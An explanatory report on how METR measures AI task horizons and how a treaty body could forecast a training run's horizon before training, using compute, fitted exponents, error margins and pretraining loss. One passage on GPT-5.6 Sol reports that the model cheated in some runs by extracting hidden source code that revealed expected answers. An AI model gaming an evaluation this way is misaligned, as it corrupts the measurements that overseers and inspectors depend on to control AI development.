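# Predicting AI task horizons before training versus measuring them after training

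## What a task horizon is and when it can be known

A task horizon measures an AI system's capability by the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model with a one-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The number is easy to picture, and for the best models it has grown exponentially since 2019. Some proposals for international control of AI therefore include a horizon trigger, a treaty clause that requires states to halt AI training once models can complete tasks above a set length.

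Suppose a treaty sets its trigger at a task horizon of one working month, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) converts to 167 hours. A company trains a model for four months, and inspectors then test it for two months and find a horizon of 200 hours. They can still bar the company's next training run or restrict access to the finished model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), but it is too late to stop the run that produced it. If the treaty is meant to keep such a model from existing, somebody has to predict the horizon before there is a model to measure.

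No agreement in force appears to require developers to stop training when a model's measured horizon reaches a set length. The most prominent recent agreement on advanced AI, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, is a voluntary commitment by leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found only a vague reference to future laws. A horizon trigger would also need monitoring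 during training, but a signatory that measured a very long horizon would have no legal duty under the accord to stop.

### How METR measures a horizon

The standard method comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear success criterion that a program can check. In the original set of 170, one three-second task was to pick out the shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to speed up a trading simulator by writing code for graphics chips.

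METR times skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically had about four human attempts. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, METR used an expert's estimate.

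Next the model tries. METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it, and runs every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task; METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure. A logistic regression then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

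Here t is the task's length, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Fitting the equation gives β, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so success and failure are equally likely.

For a small invented example, let testers give a model 100 attempts at each of four lengths.

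| Time a skilled person needs | Successes out of 100 | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 86 | 1.8 |
| 8 hours | 65 | 0.6 |
| 32 hours | 35 | −0.6 |
| 128 hours | 14 | −1.8 |

Each step down the table doubles task length twice and lowers the log-odds of success by 1.2, so β is 0.6 per doubling. The line reaches zero at 16 hours, midway between 8 and 32 hours on the logarithmic scale, so the model's horizon is 16 hours. On the same line, the model succeeds 80% of the time at 3.2 hours, a fifth of that length. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Success falls gradually with task length, and the line implies that this model would complete about 12% of tasks that take a person a month, even though its horizon is less than a tenth of the treaty's 167-hour trigger.

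A treaty that uses task horizons would have to rule out several misreadings in its text. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that explains the method, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them among a thousand workers. The human times are those of people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. "One working month" in the treaty is thus a month for a capable outsider, and possibly a few days for someone who knows the project.

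The kind of task matters even more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. So a trigger of 167 hours is undefined until the treaty names the set of tasks.

The set also has to contain tasks long enough to test the model. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added new and longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling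 time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

A trigger at 167 hours is still more than four 40-hour weeks, and timing people on tasks that long is expensive. Four attempts at one month-long task would take 668 hours of skilled work, more than a quarter of the 2,529 hours that Kwa and colleagues collected for their whole set. METR has already had to economise, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

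### What each stage of making a model reveals

A large model takes months to make, and evidence about its horizon arrives unevenly over that time.

During planning, there is no model to test, so any estimate of the future model's task horizon is a forecast based on the developer's plan and the record of earlier models. The plan covers the chips, data, training recipe and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the run will use.

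Pretraining comes next, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The developer can now track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. Loss is not measured in human time, so someone must convert it into a horizon. Testing a checkpoint directly gives limited help, because the model has learned to continue text but not yet to work through a long task with tools. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how the eventual agent will perform.

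That learning happens in post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. METR's tests can be run on checkpoints from this stage, so each checkpoint has its own horizon in the ordinary sense. Later checkpoints will probably have longer horizons.

Developers also build tools around the model during and after post-training. METR always measures a model together with a scaffold. Before a real test, its staff try the model on a small practice set, choose among several scaffolds and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. This work of drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation. A better scaffold may later lengthen a model's horizon even if its weights have not changed.

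Then the company's own staff start using the model. At this stage the developer can know the horizon about as well as anyone ever will, while outsiders know what the developer lets them know. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how large this gap can be even when the company cooperates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR see non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions. Under a treaty, an inspector would need the power to act on evidence that the public never sees.

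Outside testers sometimes get a model shortly before release. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Because training had ended, a bad result could have delayed only the release. The measurement also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

Public measurements come last and arrive late. METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some releases. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian note that the last point on METR's earlier chart dates from May 2026. The next set of figures came out on 20 November.

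### How far the frontier moves during a delay

Those months matter because the frontier (the most capable models at a given date) keeps moving. If frontier horizons double every T months, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/T) over d months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2.2 during four months of training and a further 1.5 during two months of testing, for a total of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. With the older doubling time of seven months, they would grow by a factor of only 1.8 over the same six months.

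The treaty with the 167-hour trigger would allow a new run to begin when the best existing model measures 160 hours. If the new model follows the trend, inspectors will finish testing it six months later and find a horizon of about 510 hours, three times the trigger. The overshoot is the factor by which a model's horizon exceeds the trigger when the halt takes effect. A treaty body could try to prevent it by acting earlier. A frontier at 53 hours would reach 167 in the same six months, so a body that relied on the trend alone would have to start refusing runs when the best measured model was at less than a third of the trigger. Whether that margin is right also depends on how closely individual runs follow the trend.

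### Predicting a date and predicting a run

Most published forecasts of task horizons estimate when the best models, from any developer, will reach a given length. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their 2025 trend to a one-month horizon (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The newer figures imply a much earlier date. If the best models had a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, they were about 2.1 doublings away from 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in about July 2027, or later if their starting horizon was shorter.

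Forecasts of this sort have a mixed record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she raised her guess to over 100 hours. The work week that Faisal reported in November is closer to her January forecast, but the new tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, so the result doesn't clearly show which forecast was more accurate.

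Errors also matter less when predicting a date than when predicting a single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that shift moves the crossing date by a little over four months. For a single run with a forecast horizon of 100 hours, the same error means the model's horizon could be anywhere from 43 to 230 hours, a range that includes the trigger.

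Individual models also deviate from the trend. When Cotra made her January forecast, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a measured horizon of about twelve hours. Even the fast trend, which doubles every 3.6 months, would have predicted only eight. The measurement was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump may be partly measurement error, but an inspector who had approved the training run based on the trend could not have told how much of it was real.

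A treaty body can use the trend to estimate when to start examining applications closely. It can't decide an individual application from the trend alone, because two companies may start runs on the same day with a hundredfold difference in compute, and only one of those runs may risk reaching the trigger. To decide, the body has to predict the horizon that a particular run will produce, given its compute and its developer's methods. When the application arrives, the only evidence for that prediction is the plan for the run and earlier models.

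## Forecasting a run's horizon before it starts

A company that applies to train a model can tell inspectors how much training compute it plans to use. The treaty sets its limit in hours of human work, so the inspectors need a way to convert compute into hours. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived an explicit formula for this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used it to study how the trend in task horizons would change if companies' compute grew more slowly, but inspectors could apply it to a single run.

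### From compute to hours

The formula has two inputs. C is training compute. A, the algorithmic multiplier, is the gain from better methods since some reference date. If better data and training recipes let a company do with 10^25 operations what once took 4 × 10^25, its A is 4. Multiplying the two gives the run's effective compute, AC, and the model assumes that effective compute alone determines the horizon Y:

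Y = F(AC)

On this assumption, it makes no difference whether a company doubles its compute or doubles what its methods get out of each operation. F can be any smooth function at this stage. What matters is its elasticity e, the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Growth rates then follow

growth rate of Y = e × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

METR measures Y, and outsiders can estimate C. Nobody observes A directly, so Whitfill and colleagues need a second assumption about how it grows. They take one from the economics of innovation, where a standard equation treats new ideas as the product of research effort and lets ideas become harder to find as they accumulate. Their measure of research effort is E, the compute that a company spends on experiments:

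growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^μ

Here λ and μ are positive constants. More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while a larger A slows it down because researchers have already found the easy improvements. If a company increases E at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/μ times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the gap between A's growth rate and this steady value halves within months.

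The power law then follows from history. Between 2019 and 2025, frontier horizons grew at a constant exponential rate, and so did compute. If C and E grew steadily, A did too. Every growth rate in the equation for Y is then constant, so e must be constant as well. Effective compute rose by several orders of magnitude over those years, and e must have had the same value all the way up. Only a power law has that property:

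Y = k × (AC)^e

where k is a constant. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2^e, whatever the starting point.

This derivation depends heavily on the equation for A. Horizons would also have grown steadily if e had been falling while algorithmic progress sped up just enough to compensate. That would be a coincidence, but the historical data can't rule it out, because A is the only quantity nobody measured.

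The equation for A also has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues left them out because compute may well be the main bottleneck in AI research and because doing so simplifies the mathematics. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that improve AI methods greatly accelerate progress without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human staff. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year, and with staff included, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

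So human researchers have very little effect on the result, but AI researchers could have more. Whitfill and colleagues cite compute growth of four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the appendix's equation, with their estimates for the other terms, gives a horizon that doubles about every eight months. If AI assistance made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, the doubling time would fall to a little over five months.

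There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR concluded in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI working on AI research. The first equation, Y = F(AC), can still hold, because it doesn't depend on who improves the algorithms. But inspectors can't work out A from the date and the historical rate of progress, so they need a current estimate from the company that is applying.

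### The test on two model families

Testing whether F is a power law requires models that differ in compute but share the same methods, so that A stays fixed. Model families come close, since a developer trains several sizes with nearly the same recipe. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1, which comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If F is a power law, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line within each family, with the same slope, e, in both families even though their methods differ.

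Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons in this test from scores on other benchmarks, using a method METR developed for comparing horizons across domains. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise readers to give those results less weight.

That produced 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R²).

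The fit was worse at the top, where horizons levelled off. This may be partly because Meta trained all three Llama sizes on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between them. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with its effective compute, the least that could have reached the same training loss at the best ratio. This raised R² to 0.949. The fitted slope, given only in an appendix, is about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8.

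Some levelling off remained after the correction. When Whitfill and colleagues let the elasticity decline with compute, R² rose again, to 0.972. This is weak evidence of a real bend, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits better. If the bend is real, a straight line fitted to small models will overestimate the horizon of a large one. For a treaty body, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate, because it leads the body to refuse a run that would have stayed below the trigger.

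A bigger problem is that inspectors would have to extrapolate a long way. A treaty body would be using Whitfill and colleagues' slope for models with horizons of days, but both families date from 2024, when even the best models had horizons of minutes and developers spent much less on reinforcement learning than they do now. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, partly because it comes from only two families.

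### How large the exponent is

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a much larger exponent, 0.694, from a fit of METR's horizons against estimated training compute for models from several developers and years. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, and release date predicts horizons better than compute does.

The difference from 0.454 probably comes from algorithmic progress. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a line through models from different dates overstates the effect of compute. The post's author makes the same point, citing Qwen2 72B, which used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

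A rough calculation shows that this effect is large enough. Suppose the true exponent is 0.454, compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and methods improve 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Effective compute then grows nearly 16-fold a year, and horizons grow 3.5-fold. Someone who plots horizons against compute alone will see them rise 3.5-fold for every 4.5-fold rise in compute and calculate an exponent of 0.83.

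The author later refitted the line using only OpenAI's GPT models and got 0.509. That is closer to the family estimate, but it is based on four models, again from different years.

An exponent of 0.7 therefore suits only raw compute, and only if methods keep improving alongside compute as they did in the past. Inspectors who applied it to effective compute would count algorithmic progress twice. They might still want to use it as a cautious upper estimate, since the true exponent for today's models could be higher than the one for Llama and Qwen.

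The choice of exponent changes the forecast. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, somewhat less than the full work week in Faisal's account. Suppose a company with a 27-hour model applies for a run with four times that model's effective compute. An exponent of 0.5 gives a forecast of 27 × 4^0.5 = 54 hours, while an exponent of 0.7 gives 27 × 4^0.7, or about 71 hours.

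| Effective compute, relative to the 27-hour model | Forecast with exponent 0.454 | With 0.5 | With 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 51 hours | 54 hours | 71 hours |
| 10 times | 77 hours | 85 hours | 135 hours |
| 40 times | 144 hours | 171 hours | 357 hours |

The highest forecast is 1.4 times the lowest for the smallest step and 2.5 times the lowest for the largest. Depending on the exponent, the forecast for the largest step ranges from below the 167-hour trigger to twice that length. Inspectors therefore get much more reliable forecasts from a company that scales up in small steps, with a measurement after each, than from one that makes a single large jump.

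In the first column, C is easier to check than the gain from better methods. Inspectors can calculate C by checking how many chips a company has and how long it will run them. Whitfill and colleagues estimate the gain from better methods at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. Part of that uncertainty cancels in a forecast, because a low exponent goes with a high estimate of algorithmic progress, and the horizon depends on the two combined. A company could narrow the range by training small models with its old and new recipes and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same score. But a recipe that halves the compute needed for a small model may save more or less than that in a large one.

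Two runs with the same total compute can produce different horizons if one uses more of it for reinforcement learning. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both had a lot of reinforcement learning, lie above a line through GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Outsiders don't know the best way to divide compute between training stages, so an application would have to state the planned compute for each stage.

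### Why equal multiples are not equally hard

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the horizon takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, so going from 3 to 30 minutes should be as hard as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first is much easier.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that interval, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones, so a small improvement in a model was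 enough to move its horizon from one end to the other.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the two methods nearly agree. The finding therefore leaves METR's recent horizons almost unchanged, though it has more effect on the exponent.

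If a model's ability rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, the exponent at any point equals the ability gained per doubling of compute divided by the extra difficulty per doubling of task length. The exponent is smaller where difficulty climbs more steeply with task length, so no single value can hold across tasks that range from seconds to weeks.

Another of their results partly supports the power law. Their estimates of ability, plotted on a suitable scale, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method seems to have tracked general ability quite well, even where its conversion into minutes was inaccurate. Inspectors could therefore forecast ability from effective compute, where a simple relationship is more plausible, and then convert the result into hours.

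That last conversion is the weak point for a month-long trigger. METR's tasks in this dataset extend to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. For the company with the 27-hour model, four times the effective compute, with an exponent of 0.5, doubles the horizon to 54 hours if difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate. The same gain in ability would produce a 108-hour horizon if difficulty rose half as fast beyond 27 hours, but only a 38-hour horizon if it rose twice as fast.

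Cotra gives a reason to expect the curve to flatten. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split most month-long software projects into smaller pieces and handle them separately. If AI agents can do the same, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly may itself take two months of skilled work. Even a partial effect would be dangerous for a treaty with a 167-hour trigger, since horizons would grow fastest just as they approached the trigger.

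Timing people on tasks that take 30 to 170 hours would help settle the matter, but few such measurements exist. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest.

### Forecasting from cheaper benchmarks

Long tasks are expensive, so forecasters often use ordinary benchmarks, which a developer can run cheaply on many models. A company could score its smaller models on these benchmarks, extrapolate to the planned run, and convert the predicted score into a horizon. Whitfill and colleagues used the same kind of conversion in their test.

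In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues tried several ways of predicting benchmark scores and checked them against older models. They then forecast scores on SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (AI research). They chose benchmarks that require repeated interaction so that the scores would reflect work as an agent more than stored knowledge.

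Their preferred method predicted a general capability rating from the release date, then a benchmark score from that rating. For SWE-Bench Verified at the start of 2026, it predicted 54% for simple agents and 87% for the best ones. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the method got the broad level right. But the gap between 54% and 87% came largely from how much work goes into the agent's tools and prompts, and a plan for a training run contains little information about that.

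A percentage score also tells us little near either end of its range, since two models that both score 0%, or both score close to 100%, may differ greatly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single capability scale. Each benchmark covers part of the range, and results from models tested on several benchmarks link the parts together. A forecaster can extrapolate such a scale for years, whereas a single benchmark may be useful for only one or two generations of models.

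The scale has no natural unit, though, so forecasters still have to convert it into hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such conversions with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons forecasters had inferred from the scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

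Work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks, so a model can have a long horizon on METR's tasks and a short one on company work. This seems a safer conclusion than Naam's broader one, that the influential charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. A treaty body could use the capability scale if its trigger referred to METR-style tasks and someone had calibrated the conversion on them. If the trigger referred to a company's ordinary work, the same forecast would be wrong by a factor of more than 30.

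### How earlier forecasts turned out

Whitfill and colleagues published their model in November 2025, so its predictions for the first year can already be checked. They used OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending. Under these projections, compute stays near its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly, which delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. The model therefore predicts that in 2026 the horizon will continue its earlier trend of doubling every seven months.

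METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The table projects that figure 15 months ahead under several trends, to November 2026, when the best public models had measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | 27 hours divided by the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (the 2019–2025 trend, and Whitfill and colleagues' model) | 10 hours | 2.7 |
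| 170 days (a moderately faster trend) | 15 hours | 1.8 |
| 131 days (METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023) | 26 hours | 1.1 |

The old trend was far too slow, though it does better from a later start. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and seven-month doublings from there give 16 hours a year later, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. Forecasters also actually expected the 170-day figure in August 2025. Some had thought that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by that month. When GPT-5 fell well short, they expected only moderately fast growth over the next two years, and that forecast was too low.

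The close match in the last row is less impressive than it looks. METR measured the 27 hours on a new set of tasks, so the starting and ending horizons are not quite on the same scale. The 131-day estimate also dates from January 2026, after five of the 15 months had passed.

Others noticed the faster trend but expected it to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

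If the exponent is still 0.454, this pace is hard to explain. Effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold. Compute is growing 4.5-fold a year, so methods would have to improve 35-fold, ten times the historical estimate. Methods may have improved much faster than before, but more probably, reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble METR's has raised the exponent for those tasks as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found faster progress on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Under either explanation, inspectors who relied on the Llama and Qwen slope and the historical pace of algorithmic progress would have underestimated the horizons of the 2026 runs.

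Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to judge one's own uncertainty. Her January forecast had a median of 24 hours, and its range implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.8 on a logarithmic scale. Seven weeks later, in early March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours, a change of at least 2.4 of those standard deviations. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that she raised it too far, though the new tasks limit the comparison.

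All of these forecasts concern the frontier, not individual runs. Developers probably forecast their own runs, but nobody seems to have published a series of these forecasts, registered before training and scored afterwards. A treaty could create one by requiring every application to include a predicted horizon. After twenty or thirty runs, inspectors would know how large the errors are and which companies tend to predict too low.

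### How far below the trigger a forecast must lie

Until such a record exists, the body has to assume some typical error and stay far enough below the trigger to allow for it. Errors in horizon forecasts are multiplicative, so a logarithmic scale suits them. If the logarithm of the true horizon is normally distributed around the logarithm of the forecast, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 2, about two-thirds of models will have horizons between half and twice the forecast.

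Let the body accept a 5% chance that a run crosses the trigger. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. The forecast must therefore lie 1.645 factors of 2 below the trigger:

error margin = 2^1.645 ≈ 3.1

With a trigger at 167 hours, the highest acceptable forecast is 53 hours. The company whose existing model has a 27-hour horizon would be narrowly rejected if it applied to use four times the effective compute, because its forecast is 54 hours with an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, it could use only about 2.6 times the effective compute of its existing model.

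Here 53 hours is the predicted horizon of the finished model, so the gap covers only the chance that the prediction is wrong. The earlier allowance for six months of growth also gave 53 hours, but as the horizon of the best existing model.

The margin grows quickly with the size of the error and with the body's caution.

| Typical error (one standard deviation) | Margin for a 5% chance | Highest forecast allowed | Margin for a 1% chance | Highest forecast allowed |
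| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor of 1.5 | 1.9 | 86 hours | 2.6 | 65 hours |
| Factor of 2 | 3.1 | 53 hours | 5.0 | 33 hours |
| Factor of 3 | 6.1 | 27 hours | 13 | 13 hours |

A factor of 2 is a plausible working assumption. Cotra's stated range implies 1.8, and the two slower trends in the earlier table missed by 1.8 and 2.7. But these are very few cases, and the same acceleration in 2026 caused the error in all of them. A forecast for a single run could be more accurate because the inspectors know its compute, or less accurate because individual models scatter around the trend.

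Errors in the human times used to measure horizons matter less here than one might expect. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Such an error shifts the horizons of the existing model and the new one by about the same factor, so it largely cancels if inspectors use the same tasks and human times for both and the treaty defines its trigger by those measurements.

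Most of the forecasts for 2026 were too low, and a consistent bias like this does not cancel out. If a method's forecasts are typically too low by a factor of 1.6, the margin must be multiplied by 1.6, which raises it to about 5 and lowers the highest acceptable forecast to 33 hours. Assuming a normal distribution may also understate the chance of large surprises, particularly if difficulty levels off for tasks longer than 30 hours.

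The 5% also applies to each run separately. If the body approved 14 runs right at the limit and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one crossed the trigger would be 51%. If the errors had a common cause, crossings would cluster, and several companies might pass the trigger in the same few months. A body that wants a low chance of any crossing over several years therefore needs a limit closer to the 1% column.

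If forecasts can be off by a factor of 3, the highest forecast the body could approve, even in the 5% column, is 27 hours, which is already the measured horizon of the best public models. The body would have to refuse every run whose developer expected it to beat those models. If inspectors could reduce the error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5, the ceiling would rise from 53 to 86 hours. Their first chance to do so comes when the run starts and they can see its pretraining loss.

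## Using pretraining loss as an early signal

Inspectors with access to a training run could follow its loss from the first days, months before there is an agent to test. If a new training method uses compute more efficiently, loss falls faster than it did for the company's previous model at the same training compute, and inspectors could see this without knowing what changed. They could then begin to measure the algorithmic multiplier A, which they could only estimate when the company applied.

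A count of training operations doesn't capture this gain, which is now large. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing safety limits on loss. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. If that is right, tracking the predictor means tracking the main source of progress.

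### What the number measures

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, depends on how much probability a model gave to the text that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the sentence up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The tester looks up the probability of the correct token, takes its negative natural logarithm, and averages over all N tokens:

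log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

With invented probabilities for a weaker and a stronger model, the calculation looks like this.

| Correct next token | Weaker model's probability | −ln p | Stronger model's probability | −ln p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| really | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
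| Average (log-perplexity) | | 1.07 | | 0.80 |

Perplexity is e raised to this average. The weaker model's perplexity is about 2.9, so its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

The result also depends on how the developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose another developer's system treats "really like" as one token, and its model gives that token a probability of 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. This model is as good at predicting the sentence as the weaker model in the table, but its average is 1.61 instead of 1.07 because the same total is divided by two tokens instead of three. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this effect. The choice of text matters too, since some texts are much easier to predict than others.

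### OpenAI's values and the proposed limits

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on a set of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.732.

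If these are averages per token, as in Raschka's explanation, they convert to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI's internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
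| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Only seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that does new mathematics. Post-training accounts for part of the difference in ability. The gap is also an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated names, are easy enough that even old models predict them well. The gains probably come mainly from the few tokens that are hard to predict without understanding what the program does.

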